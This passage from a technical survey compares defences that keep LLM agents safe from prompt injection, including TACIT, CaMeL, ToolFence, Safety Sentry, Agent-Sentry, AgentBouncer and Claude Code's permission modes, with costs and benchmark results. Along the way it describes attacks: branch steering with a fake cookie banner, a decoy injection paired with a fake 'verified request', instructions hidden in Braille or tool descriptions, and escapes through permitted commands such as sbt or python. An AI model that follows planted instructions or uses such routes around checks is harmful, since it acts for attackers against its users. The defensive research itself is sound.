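Later work by the same group suggests that TACIT's low retry rates don't hold for all systems of this kind. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a program calls a model at run time to write a missing piece of the program's code. The compiler checks each piece against the surrounding program. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, it rejected 8.6 per cent of the pieces in a research test and 22.4 per cent in τ²-bench's retail tasks, where the average task needed 7.1 new attempts. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it rejected 3.2 per cent on retail tasks but 89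 per cent on telecom tasks.

With DeepSeek V4 Flash, LACUNA solved 76 per cent of 392 τ²-bench tasks, compared with 90 per cent for standard tool calls. That is about 55 fewer tasks, though Zhao and colleagues call the results "on par". LACUNA requires more of a model than TACIT does, and the two papers use different models and settings, so compile-time checks may not have caused the whole loss. Still, an operator should measure the retry rate with the intended model and tasks before relying on TACIT's figures.

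Checking a whole snippet before it runs can stop an error from leaving a task half done. Zhao and colleagues give the example of code that subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where a number is required. The compiler rejects the whole snippet, so the balance stays at 100. A gateway that checks each call separately can block the third call of a task, but it can't undo the first two. However, a snippet that compiles can still fail partway through, for example when it tries to open a file outside its folder.

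### Library code and the port of Scala's collections

TACIT's shared library, which includes the wrapper and the connection to the trusted model, has about 1,000 lines of Scala. For each kind of work, an operator also needs a facade, which is a set of Scala functions and data types that stand for the existing tools. The airline and retail facades have a few hundred lines each, about as many as the tool descriptions they replace. Ten facades of 300 lines each would bring the total to about 4,000 lines.

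The shared library requires people who understand capture checking, but Odersky and colleagues say that the facades don't. An agent can draft a facade from existing tool descriptions for a person to review. The library needs more careful review, because some of its code has to use features that the compiler forbids in snippets. Programmers mark such code as safe, and the compiler accepts the marking without checking it. A mistaken marking affects every snippet that uses the code.

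Xu and colleagues added capture checking to the existing collections in Scala's standard library, such as lists and sets, and to some related code. They changed about 1,400 lines, which is roughly 3 per cent of all lines or 4.5 per cent of those that contain code. About 88 per cent of functions and 87 per cent of classes kept their signatures. Most of the other functions needed only a short addition to one type.

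In 25 places, Xu and colleagues had to tell the compiler to ignore a capture set. One involves an object that steps through several lists in turn. After a program adds another list, the type of an older reference to the object can omit some of the capabilities the object can now use. A collections library seldom controls access to files, but the same gap in a permission library could give a snippet access that its type doesn't show.

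Capture checking added 3.9 seconds, or about 15 per cent, to the time needed to compile the converted library on a desktop computer, bringing the total to 29.2 seconds. The time of less than a second for an agent's snippets includes this check.

Pham, Bračevac and colleagues (2026) report in *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* that capture checking now covers 81.7 per cent of the standard library's code, up from 66.7 per cent in Scala 3.8.0. They made part of this increase possible by letting a type allow or exclude a whole group of capabilities. Previously, a programmer could list the capabilities a function may use but couldn't write "anything except this group". The standard library needed 165 such annotations, and Pham and colleagues noticed no increase in compile time, although they haven't studied it in detail.

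### An experimental feature and commands outside Scala

Capture checking is still experimental, and Scala's documentation for version 3.7.2 calls it "highly experimental and unstable". TACIT also depends on safe mode, a restricted form of the language that removes features an agent could use to get around the checks. Scala's release notes introduce safe mode in version 3.8.3, also as an experiment, and recommend it for code written by agents. The developers said in the *Scala 3.8.0 release thread* that they planned to keep the same features in 3.9, a release with long-term support, and to promote only features already in preview. Capture checking will therefore probably remain experimental in 3.9. A company that uses TACIT should expect to adapt its library when the compiler changes.

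The type system doesn't cover some leaks. For example, a function that handles a secret can run longer if the secret starts with A, so anyone who measures the running time learns something about the secret. Odersky and colleagues don't try to prevent this. The compiler also doesn't check that a permitted operation is the right one, so an agent can still cancel the wrong reservation.

Outside commands are a bigger practical problem, because a snippet with the right capability can start another program, and the Scala compiler has no control over what that program does. TACIT limits snippets to a list of permitted commands, so the protection depends on what those commands can do. An example in the library's documentation permits `python` and runs a script with it. The type checker doesn't check that script, so an agent that can write it can read secrets and send them anywhere the computer's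 other controls allow.

Odersky and colleagues recommend permitting only specific safe commands and running TACIT in a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections that every program inside it can use. They name `git diff` and `sbt` as examples of safe commands. But `sbt`, which builds Scala projects, runs code from the project's own build files, so an agent that can edit those files can use `sbt` to run almost anything. A coding agent has to both edit and build projects, so its operator needs the sandbox as well as the compiler's checks.

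## Permissions attached to data: CaMeL

Like TACIT, CaMeL has a model write a program for each task. TACIT's compiler checks the program before it runs, while CaMeL attaches permissions to the data and checks them as the program runs. Edoardo Debenedetti and his colleagues described the system in March 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. The permission checks probably take milliseconds, but CaMeL also needs long programs and extra model calls, which made tasks 13 times slower in one test. It also completes far fewer ordinary tasks than an undefended agent.

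### One email and two models

A shop owner might tell an assistant to read Alice's latest email and send the sales report to the address she gives in it. CaMeL divides this work between two models to keep an instruction planted in the email from changing the plan, according to the technology news site TechSpot. A privileged model plans the actions without ever seeing the text of an email or document. A quarantined model, which has no tools or memory, reads that text.

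The privileged model writes a program in a restricted form of Python, using only the owner's request and the descriptions of the tools. In simplified form, it could look like this:

```python
email = get_last_email(sender="Alice")
address = ask_quarantined("Where should the report go?", email)
report = read_file("sales.pdf")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, the instruction has no effect, because no line of the program forwards the mailbox and the quarantined model can't add one.

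Planted text can still change the value of `address`. It might cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address. The program would then make the calls that the privileged model wrote, but send the report to the attacker.

### A tag on every value

To catch the wrong recipient, the interpreter keeps a tag on every value. According to Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on CaMeL, the tag records where the value came from and who may read it. In the example, the tags could be:

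| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `email` | Alice's message | the owner and Alice |
| `address` | Alice's message, through the quarantined model | the owner and Alice |
| `report` | the shop's files | the owner, Alice and the accountant |

CaMeL's developers call these tags "capabilities", but unlike a capability in AgentCap or TACIT, a CaMeL tag only describes a piece of data and grants no permissions.

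The permission comes from policies, which are Python functions that the interpreter runs before a tool call. A policy for `send_email` could be as short as this:

```python
def may_send(to, attachment):
    return to in readers(attachment)
```

The attacker isn't among the report's permitted readers, so the policy returns false. The interpreter can then block the email or ask the owner. It does the same if Alice wants to send the report to her new assistant, who isn't on the list yet. If it asks, the task waits until the owner answers a question about a harmless email.

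### Ordinary tasks lost

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, quote CaMeL's published results on AgentDojo because they couldn't fully reproduce them. With GPT-4o, CaMeL completed 53.6 per cent of the clean tasks (52 of 97), and no attack succeeded. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' own runs, the undefended agent completed 83.0 per cent. The difference of 29 points is only a rough measure of how much CaMeL reduces task completion, because the two results come from different groups.

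Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, ran both versions themselves. The table gives the percentage of clean AgentDojo tasks that each model completed.

| Model | Undefended | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max | 66.3 | 43.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.5 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8 | 37.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3 | 32.1 |

CaMeL lost between 20 and 26 points (roughly 20 to 25 of 97 tasks), while AgentCap lost three to seven. Li and colleagues had little reason to get the best results from CaMeL, since they were testing it as a rival to their own system, ToolFence, and had to adapt CaMeL's code to their set-up. But the published result with GPT-4o also suggests a large loss.

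Some of this loss comes with the design, because the privileged model has to plan every step without seeing the data, and some tasks depend on steps that only the data reveals. Li and colleagues give the example of a website that emails the user a one-time code with instructions to enter it on a confirmation page. A request to do whatever is on Bob's list has the same problem. Other tasks fail because the program contains an error.

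Attacks also disrupt an undefended agent's ordinary work, which makes CaMeL compare more favourably. With Qwen3-max, the undefended agent's completion rate fell from 66.3 to 55.2 per cent under attack, while CaMeL's stayed about the same, at 45.2. With GPT-4o, the undefended agent's rate fell to 50.0 per cent, below CaMeL's published 54.5. Using CaMeL therefore sacrifices much less task completion for an agent that is constantly attacked than for one that is rarely attacked.

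### Two to six times the tokens

Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that, for the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o, CaMeL needs 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens of an undefended agent. The token counts they publish give different ratios:

| Tokens per task | Undefended | CaMeL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, median | 2,004 | 3,643 | 1.8 |
| Output, median | 271 | 585 | 2.2 |
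| Input, mean | 3,764 | 13,463 | 3.6 |
| Output, mean | 303 | 1,843 | 6.1 |

The ratios they report for their own defence do match the medians in the same table, so the two figures for CaMeL may come from a different set of runs. All the counts leave out the tool descriptions, which every model also has to read.

The means are much higher than the medians because a few tasks use very large numbers of tokens. An operator pays for all the tasks, so budgets should use the means. Output tokens affect the bill most, since providers usually charge several times as much for them as for input tokens.

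### Where the 75 extra seconds go

Li and colleagues timed 200 AgentDojo cases with Qwen3-max. The undefended agent averaged 6.31 seconds and CaMeL averaged 81.7 seconds, about 13 times as long. AgentDojo has only 97 tasks without an attack, so more than half of the cases must have included an attack, unless some of those 97 tasks ran more than once.

CaMeL seems to slow agents down more under attack than on clean tasks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues compared it with their own filter on the banking and Slack tasks, using GPT-4o. CaMeL took 1.2 times as long as the filter on clean tasks and 2.5 times as long on attacked ones. Across all of AgentDojo, the filter took 3.3 times as long as an undefended agent on clean tasks and 3.5 times as long on attacked ones. Multiplying these ratios suggests that CaMeL takes about four times as long as an undefended agent on clean tasks and about nine times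 as long under attack. These estimates are rough because the ratios come from different groups of tasks.

Leaving out the tools' own running time, a CaMeL task takes

(1 + r) × g + q × e + n × c

Here g is the time the privileged model takes to write the program, and r is the number of times it rewrites the program after an error. The program calls the quarantined model q times, and each call takes time e. The program also makes n tool calls, and the interpreter takes time c to check the tags for each one.

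Li and colleagues blame the delay mainly on repeated program writing and other model calls, but they also mention the time taken to analyse the data flow at every tool call. They didn't time the two separately, but other measurements allow an estimate. Foerster and colleagues found that the programs CaMeL writes for AgentDojo contain an average of 4.9 tool calls. Chinaei's ARM, which also traces arguments back to their sources, took less than a millisecond per check. At one millisecond each, five checks would take 5 milliseconds of the 75 seconds that CaMeL added, and even at 100 milliseconds each they would take half a second.

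Nearly all the rest must be time spent waiting for models. In a hypothetical case where each attempt at writing the program takes 20 seconds, the privileged model needs three attempts, and the quarantined model makes five four-second calls, the total is 80 seconds. A faster interpreter would make almost no difference, but a model that wrote a correct program on the first attempt would save 40 seconds.

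### Planning for screens the model can't see

A computer-use agent operates a computer by looking at screenshots, moving the pointer, clicking and typing. This is a hard case for CaMeL because the privileged model has to write the whole program without seeing the screen.

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to this kind of work with a fixed routine. The program has a quarantined vision model describe what is on the screen, then has a quarantined model compare the description with a guess, such as "a cookie banner is visible". It then takes the branch that the privileged model wrote for that case. About half the steps in such a program are fallbacks that don't run.

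| Average per program | AgentDojo | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |

Foerster and colleagues left out the policies on tags, so their results show CaMeL's overhead without any policy checks. A policy can deal with `send_email` because the call always means the same thing, but a click at one point on the screen might log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is displayed there.

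Foerster and colleagues tested the system on OSWorld, a suite of 369 tasks in applications such as Chrome and LibreOffice. With one attempt per task, UI-TARS, a small open model, completed 24.4 per cent of them without CaMeL and about 22 per cent with it. They present an improvement of 19 per cent, to 29.0 per cent, but that figure counts a task as completed if any of three attempts with CaMeL succeeded. All these percentages include 30 tasks that OSWorld can't score automatically and counts as successes.

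Foerster and colleagues say that larger models keep up to 57 per cent of their performance with CaMeL. The figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without CaMeL. With CaMeL, the model completed 62 of them within five attempts, but only 31 on the first. A user can seldom run a task five times and keep the best result, especially if the task sends messages or changes files.

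No policies were in place to refuse actions, so these losses come from planning without seeing the data. They also depend heavily on how well the privileged model plans. On a set of 60 tasks, it had 11 successes in three attempts with a general prompt and 35 with the detailed prompt and fixed routine. Adapting CaMeL to a new kind of work will probably require time to develop such a prompt.

### Tokens and dollars for computer use

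Foerster and colleagues counted tokens on 17 OSWorld tasks. GPT-5 wrote the programs and UI-TARS read the screen.

| Set-up | Input tokens (millions) | Output tokens (millions) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 1.80 | 0.01 | not charged |
| CaMeL | 2.95 | 0.46 | $5.40 |
| CaMeL with one extra check | 8.44 | 0.61 | $11.57 |
| CaMeL with two extra checks | 10.93 | 0.98 | $18.37 |
| Fides | 51.72 | 1.87 | $76.07 |

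CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens in total as the undefended agent, but about 35 times as many output tokens. Output tokens usually cost more than input tokens, so the total understates CaMeL's relative cost. No ratio in dollars is available, because the researchers ran UI-TARS on their own computers and counted its use as free in the undefended runs.

The defended and undefended runs may also have allowed different numbers of attempts. The defended runs allowed five per task, but Foerster and colleagues don't specify how many the undefended runs allowed. If the undefended runs allowed only one, CaMeL used fewer tokens per attempt than the undefended agent.

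Writing the programs cost $3.90 of the $5.40, and the quarantined model's work cost the other $1.50. The total is about 32 cents per task, which covers up to five attempts.

Fides, a related system, also keeps untrusted text away from its planner, but it calls the planner again before every step and sends it the full history each time. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL, which writes the whole program at once, but cost 14 times as much. CaMeL is still expensive compared with having no defence.

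The extra checks in the table substitute for the missing policies. Without policies, an attacker can misdirect the agent by placing a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The program looks for a cookie banner, the vision model returns the position of the fake one, and the agent clicks through to the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, because the attacker steers the program into a branch it already contains.

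One check has another model compare the proposed click with the web page's underlying structure, and the other adds a model that examines the screenshot. Together they more than tripled the cost of CaMeL. They detected the fake banner in five of ten trials and raised a false alarm on three of the 17 harmless tasks. An ordinary policy on tags would cost far less, but it needs tools whose calls have a fixed meaning.

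### Who writes the policies

According to Foerster and colleagues, somebody who knows the field has to write the policies by hand, because there is no method for deriving them automatically. Most users can't judge which permission creates which risk, and they differ in what they are willing to share. The researchers conclude that people can't do this work alone and that it needs a specially trained model, but they warn that such a model could write incorrect policies.

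CaMeL's policies apply to a tool in every task, whereas Progent's model writes new policies for each request. But someone also has to decide who may read each file and message. In the shop, the policy for `send_email` is one line long, but the list of people who may read the sales report changes whenever the owner hires an accountant or loses a supplier. If the list is too short, the assistant asks unnecessary questions. If it includes a former employee, the policy allows the assistant to send that person the report.

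An operator also has to install and maintain CaMeL's special interpreter. Bhagwatkar and colleagues consider the interpreter and the policies a heavy burden and propose a much simpler defence.

### A filter with the same score

Their defence, the Sanitizer, is a language model that rewrites every tool result to remove planted instructions. It needs no policies or special interpreter. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, no attack succeeded against either the Sanitizer or CaMeL. The agent completed 74.1 per cent of the clean tasks with the Sanitizer and 53.6 per cent with CaMeL, so CaMeL would be hard to justify on these figures alone.

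Bhagwatkar and colleagues then tried stronger attacks on the Slack tasks. They disguised the instructions as harmless notes, and if that failed, they had a model revise the attack up to ten times using the filter's responses. The attack success rate against the Sanitizer rose from zero to 30 per cent. In one case, the planted text contained an obvious attack as a decoy and a second instruction labelled as a verified request from the user. The Sanitizer removed only the decoy, and the agent sent the attacker's message. In another, the attacker wrote the instruction in Braille, and the Sanitizer translated it into English for the agent.

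Neither trick could add an action to a CaMeL program, because the privileged model finishes the program before any model reads the planted text. This holds however well the attack is disguised, since the protection doesn't depend on recognising it. Willison (2025) wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that he had seen very little progress towards a robust solution in two and a half years, and that CaMeL was an exception.

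The guarantee covers the program's structure, and protection for the values inside it depends on the policies. The guarantee also requires that the privileged model read only trustworthy text. Li and colleagues tested CaMeL on MCPTox, a suite that hides instructions in tool descriptions. The privileged model needs those descriptions to write its program, so the hidden instructions can reach it. With Qwen3-max, 12.3 per cent of the attacks succeeded against CaMeL, compared with 38.1 per cent without a defence.

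CaMeL also did worse on AgentLAB, where attackers spread an instruction over several records that the agent reads during a long task. Attacks succeeded 35.2 per cent of the time, compared with 76.3 per cent for the undefended agent. An operator who uses CaMeL therefore still has to review tools' descriptions before installing them and restrict where sensitive values may come from.

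## Asking a second model when no grant fits: ToolFence

CaMeL fixes its whole program before it sees any data. ToolFence, which Li and colleagues built at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, also starts from the user's request, but it can add permissions during the task. Ordinary code checks each call against the existing grants, and a model judge reviews a call only when no grant covers it.

On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, ToolFence took 10.3 seconds per task, 1.6 times as long as an undefended agent, compared with 13 times for CaMeL. It completed 64.3 per cent of the 97 clean tasks, about two fewer than the undefended agent.

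### What a grant contains

Before the agent reads any outside text, a separate model receives the user's request and a trusted list of tools, and writes the first grants. Each grant names a tool, the stage of the task at which the agent may use it, and usually a maximum number of uses. It also has a rule for each argument:

- A sensitive argument may have to equal an exact value from the user's request or from a trusted record.
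- It may instead have to come from a specified part of another tool's output, such as the sender field of an email.
- The agent can freely choose arguments that aren't sensitive.

If the user asks the agent to pay BillPay $100, the grant allows one payment of $100 to BillPay. If planted text leads the agent to propose paying Mallory, the code refuses without consulting a model.

Li and colleagues describe this bookkeeping as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places as a process advances. The software itself keeps a ledger of grants, stages, tool results and remaining uses. A tool result can supply an argument's value but can't create a grant.

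The code reserves one use before a call runs. It deducts the use if the call succeeds and releases it if the call is confirmed to have failed. If the connection breaks and the outcome is unknown, the use stays reserved. This prevents a double payment, but a person or another program has to find out what happened before the agent can try again.

The operator also has to maintain the list of tools, which records each tool's effect and its sensitive arguments. A model can draft the list from the tools' descriptions, but a mistake in a tool's entry weakens every grant for that tool. For example, if the list marks a payment's recipient as not sensitive, the agent can pay anyone.

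### A search that the first plan left out

Suppose a user asks an agent to reply to Alice's latest email and attach the file "budget" from a cloud drive. The first grants cover reading the email and sending one reply, but not searching the drive. The task then continues as follows:

1. The agent proposes a search for "budget". No grant covers it, so the code refuses the call and records a request for a new grant.
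2. The judge receives the user's request and a description of the proposed permission. The description names the search tool, classifies its effect as reading, and requires the search term to appear in the user's request.
3. The judge approves, because the agent has to find the file before it can attach it. The code adds the grant to the ledger.
4. The agent proposes the search again. This time the call matches a grant, so it runs.
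5. The agent proposes the reply. The code checks that the recipient is the address in the email's sender field and that the attachment came from the search.

Besides the time the judge takes, the refusal in step 1 adds a call to the agent's own model. But the agent can then finish a task that a fixed plan would have blocked.

The judge doesn't read the email or the file, so an attacker can't address it directly through either one. Its published prompt also leaves out the concrete argument values, although the paper says elsewhere that the judge receives them. The prompt tells the judge to refuse if the agent has invented a sensitive value or if the judge is in doubt.

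A grant that accepts any account number found in a named bill has the same weakness as an AgentCap policy that trusts file contents, because someone who can edit the bill can choose the payee.

### Removing one part at a time

Li and colleagues removed ToolFence's parts one at a time to find out what each contributes. They used Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, and 800 attacked cases from Agent Security Bench (ASB), a test suite with ten kinds of agent. The attackers planted text in tool results or in the agent's stored memory.

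| Set-up | Running time | Judge calls per task | Attack success rate (%) | Tasks completed under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 1.0× | 0 | 45.4 | 40.1 |
| Judge on every call | 3.6× | 2.8 | 7.0 | 42.0 |
| Full ToolFence | 1.8× | 0.9 | 5.1 | 44.3 |
| Without the cache of approvals | 2.4× | 1.8 | 5.1 | 44.3 |
| Without automatic approval of simple reads | 2.2× | 1.6 | 5.1 | 43.8 |
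| Without argument checks | 1.7× | 0.7 | 24.0 | 45.0 |
| Without grants during the task | 1.5× | 0 | 4.8 | 35.8 |

Judging every call required an average of 2.8 judgments per task and added 2.6 times the duration of an undefended task. Each judgment therefore took almost as long as a whole undefended task, which is possible because these tasks are short.

The full system takes 1.8 times as long as the undefended agent, but the version that never calls the judge takes 1.5 times as long. Most of the delay therefore seems to come from writing the first grants and other fixed work, which should matter less in longer tasks.

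Removing the argument checks raises the attack success rate from 5.1 to 24.0 per cent, or from about 41 successful attacks to 192. Without them, an attacker can use a permitted tool with a different recipient or destination. The checks run in ordinary code, and removing them saves very little time.

Without grants during the task, the agent completes about 68 fewer of the 800 tasks and does worse than an undefended agent under the same attacks. The attack success rate hardly changes. In this test, the judge mainly let legitimate work continue, while the argument checks provided much of the protection.

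Someone should repeat these tests independently, because the paper's main results contain an odd pattern. All 108 percentages for Qwen3-max on ASB, AgentLAB and MCPTox have a first decimal digit between 1 and 5. In ordinary measurements, about half would have a 0 or a digit from 6 to 9 in that place. Li and colleagues don't explain the pattern, which also affects their figures for CaMeL on those suites.

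### How finer limits changed wrongful approvals

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues tested how narrow a grant has to be. They collected proposed calls from a small model, Qwen3-8B, on AgentDojo's banking tasks and on ASB cases with poisoned memory. They added legitimate calls and two kinds of constructed violation, using a grant at the wrong stage and using it after its uses had run out. The final set had 285 unauthorised calls and 227 legitimate ones, plus 39 model errors that they left out of the rates.

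| Limits in the grant | Unauthorised calls accepted, out of 285 | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 254 | 89.1 |
| Tool and source of arguments | 231 | 81.1 |
| Tool, source and stage | 118 | 41.4 |
| Tool, source, stage and number of uses | 5 | 1.8 |

None of these limits blocked a legitimate call. On clean banking tasks, the completion rate fell from 41.7 per cent with the tool limit alone to 39.6 per cent with all four.

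The limits on stage and number of uses each stopped 113 calls, and these appear to be the constructed violations. If so, the large drops reflect how many such cases the researchers added and are weak evidence of how often real attackers try them. Of the other 59 unauthorised calls, the tool limit stopped 31 and the source limit stopped 23.

All five calls that got through came from one task, in which the user's request lists the attacker's account as a new landlord's. No check on a value's source can catch this, because the user supplied the account.

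### The price of a judgment in three other systems

Other systems vary widely in how often they ask a model for a decision. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) describes a small model that reviews every step. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) uses a judge only for actions that two faster checks can't settle. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) uses a model to judge what a coding agent's tools actually do on the computer.

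| System | What the judge reviews | Time per judgment | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | every step, about 5.5 per task | 1.57 s | about 8.7 s |
| Agent-Sentry | 3.1% of actions, with about 2 actions per task | 1.2 s | 0.07 s |
| AgentBouncer | 7.8 operations per task | 3.3 s | 47 s |

The tasks differ greatly in length, so the formula for added time allows a fairer comparison than the last column. For 100 calls in sequence, reviewing each one at Safety Sentry's speed adds 157 seconds, while sending 3.1 per cent of them to Agent-Sentry's judge adds about 3.7 seconds.

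#### Safety Sentry

Safety Sentry returns "execute", "ask" or "refuse", with a reason. For "ask", it also writes a question for the user. The review added 42 per cent to the 3.75 seconds per step taken by GPT-5.5, the agent in the test. Llama Guard 3, which returns only "safe" or "unsafe", took 0.15 seconds on the same hardware. Output length explains part of the difference, averaging 78 tokens for Safety Sentry and 3 for Llama Guard.

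An operator can adjust how often the system asks. Unless "refuse" is the most likely answer, the software calculates

q = p(execute) / (p(execute) + p(ask))

where each p is the probability that the model gives to that answer. The action runs if q reaches a chosen threshold, and otherwise the user gets a question. At a threshold of 0.68, the system asked unnecessarily in 5.05 per cent of the steps that should have run, and ran 4.96 per cent of those that needed a question. The best threshold was 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing service.

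The rate of unnecessary questions rose to 16.5 per cent on an email service that was not in the training data. These error rates also depend on what counts as a necessary question. Two language models assigned the labels, and Chen and colleagues settled disagreements and checked the test set.

#### Agent-Sentry

Agent-Sentry learns from records of earlier runs. A classifier examines the order of the calls and the source of each argument, and settles 96.1 per cent of decisions. A list of argument values from harmless runs settles another 0.8 per cent. The judge takes 1.2 seconds per decision but handles only the rest, so it adds very little time to the average task. A typical task has two actions, so judging both would add 2.4 seconds.

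The low share of decisions sent to the judge depends on having suitable training records. Sequeira and Iqbal used 5,380 runs to train and test the system. A version with hand-written patterns instead of the trained classifier sent 31 per cent of decisions to the judge, which would add about 0.74 seconds per task. The trained version allowed 96.4 per cent of harmless runs on tasks like those in its training data, but only 64.4 per cent on the original tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a related suite.

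The judge alone allowed 98.0 per cent of harmless runs and blocked 95.4 per cent of attacks, close to the full system's results of 96.4 per cent and 96.8 per cent respectively. On these tests, the faster checks therefore did more to save time than to improve accuracy. But the judge needed a carefully tuned prompt to perform this well. With a basic prompt, it allowed 82.0 per cent of harmless runs and blocked 75.5 per cent of attacks, which supports the decision not to rely on the judge alone.

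#### AgentBouncer

AgentBouncer checks system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system when it opens a file or starts another program. It also inspects web requests through a proxy. It can therefore stop harm that a check on tool calls would miss. In one test, a tool called validate_patch worked as described but also tried to delete a system file containing password data. AgentBouncer denied the deletion, and the rest of the tool continued.

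A typical coding task produced 28,167 such operations. A preset list of 60 permissions settled 96.69 per cent of them and stored decisions settled 3.28 per cent, leaving 7.8 operations for the judge. Joos and Pradel calculate that sending every operation to the judge would take 25.5 hours and cost about $13 per task.

Even with these shortcuts, ToolFence raised the average time per task from 60 to 108 seconds, or 79 per cent, on 85 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of real software faults. Model costs rose by 38 per cent, or about a third of a cent per task. The judgments account for about 26 of the 47 added seconds. Intercepting thousands of system calls probably explains much of the rest, so a faster judge would remove only part of the delay.

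The judge lets ordinary work continue here too. Without it, AgentBouncer denied everything outside the preset list. No attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.24 per cent of the tasks. With the judge, the agent solved 72.94 per cent, but 36 of 340 attacks succeeded. A wrong denial usually does little damage, because it blocks one system call and many tools can continue without it. AgentBouncer denied something in 3.42 per cent of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25 per cent of them failed.

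### When a stored approval covers too much

ToolFence's cache cuts the number of judgments from 1.8 to 0.9 per task, and the running time from 2.4 to 1.8 times that of an undefended agent. A stored approval contains rules without specific values. For example, it may permit a transfer if both the recipient and the amount come from the user's request. After the judge approves this for a payment to one account, a later user can name a different account without a new judgment. The saving is largest for operators whose agents repeat the same few kinds of task.

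An approval that was sensible for one task can be wrong for another. Suppose the judge lets an agent take a payee from a bill because the user asked the agent to pay it. In a later session, another user only wants a summary of a bill, but planted text makes the agent propose a payment. The stored approval describes the same tool and the same source of the payee, but not the original task. ToolFence checks a reused approval against the new session's policies, so it blocks the payment only if those policies exclude it. The attack success rate on ASB was the same with and without the cache, but Li and colleagues don't report an attack designed to exploit stored approvals.

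AgentBouncer avoids this problem by deleting its stored decisions after each task. But its judge can extend an approval from one file to a whole folder, which creates a similar risk within a task. In one test, a harmless command read a file about the computer's processors, and the judge approved reading everything under /sys, a large system directory. A malicious tool later read a different setting there without the judge checking the request. That setting was hardly sensitive, but the same mistake with a folder containing passwords would be serious. Stored decisions allowed two of the 36 successful attacks.

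Long tasks give attackers more chances to obtain a broad approval. Instructions scattered over many records, as in AgentLAB, can make a harmful action look like a necessary step. Attacks against ToolFence succeeded much more often on AgentLAB than on AgentDojo, where none succeeded.

| Model on AgentLAB | Attack success rate, undefended (%) | Attack success rate with ToolFence (%) |
|---|---|---|
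| GPT-4.1-mini | 78.4 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-max | 76.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.1 | 38.3 |

According to Li and colleagues, some attacks succeeded because the judge approved permissions that were too broad. In others, the attacker added false options to the records, and the agent chose one that its existing grants allowed. They don't report how many attacks were of each kind.

Reusing an approval saves time but increases the damage if the approval was a mistake. If a judgment takes 1.2 seconds, reusing one approval for 100 further calls saves two minutes, but a wrong approval can let all 100 calls through without another review. The saving may justify the risk for searches in public documents. For payments, an operator can limit each approval to one use and accept the extra 1.2 seconds per call.

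## Asking the user: permission prompts in Claude Code

A system can also leave the decision to the person who gave the agent its task. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026, it asked the user by default before most of these actions, and users approved nearly every request. A model now makes this decision by default, partly because Anthropic doubts that users were still reading what they approved.

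### The question and its answers

In what Anthropic now calls Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that change files, run shell commands (text commands to the operating system) or use the network. An example prompt in Anthropic's current documentation shows a short description, "Run the test suite", and the exact command, `npm test`. The user can answer yes, answer no, switch to auto mode, or choose "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". A user who answers yes or no can add a comment. If the user refuses without a comment, the agent stops and waits for new instructions.

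Choosing "Don't ask again" creates a grant. Claude Code writes a rule into a settings file in the project, and the rule applies to every later session there. The rule contains an asterisk, which matches any text, so it covers `npm test` with any options. It has no expiry date and no limit on uses, whereas AgentCap's grant for a bank transfer lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. Approval to edit files lasts only until the session ends.

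Users can also write rules by hand to allow a command, deny it or require a question each time. Ordinary code applies these rules, so the model can't override them. The code tests the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and the first match decides. A rule that denies every `aws` command therefore also blocks `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files, even if another rule allows it. Deleting a rule takes effect at the agent's next tool call, but somebody has to remember that the rule exists.

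### What runs without a question

Claude Code has six permission modes. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists what each one lets the agent do without asking.

| Mode | What runs without a question |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading |
| Accept edits | Reading, file edits and common file commands |
| Plan | Reading, and commands that the model judge approves |
| Auto | Everything, subject to the model judge |
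| Don't ask | Only what the user has approved in advance |
| Bypass permissions | Everything |

Even in Manual mode, read-only commands such as `ls` and `grep` normally run without a prompt. An attempt to delete the home directory or another critical folder triggers a prompt or a refusal in every mode, unless the user has turned that protection off.

Chen and colleagues object to asking permission by category of action, because writing to a scratch file can then produce the same interruption as deleting a home directory. Users have responded by removing prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5 per cent of active users of the terminal version had written an allow rule for shell commands by June. It also reports that 5 per cent allow every shell command and another 43 per cent have rules that permit practically as much, such as one for all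 Python commands. It doesn't make clear whether the last two figures are shares of all users or only of those with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses permissions.

Prompting for every command can leave an agent with more standing authority than a less demanding check would. Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, adopted auto mode because tired engineers were moving towards bypassing the checks altogether.

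### A fixed boundary in place of questions

Claude Code can also run commands in a sandbox whose boundary is enforced by the operating system. Commands run without a prompt unless they need to cross that boundary. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced the number of permission prompts by 84 per cent in Anthropic's internal tests.

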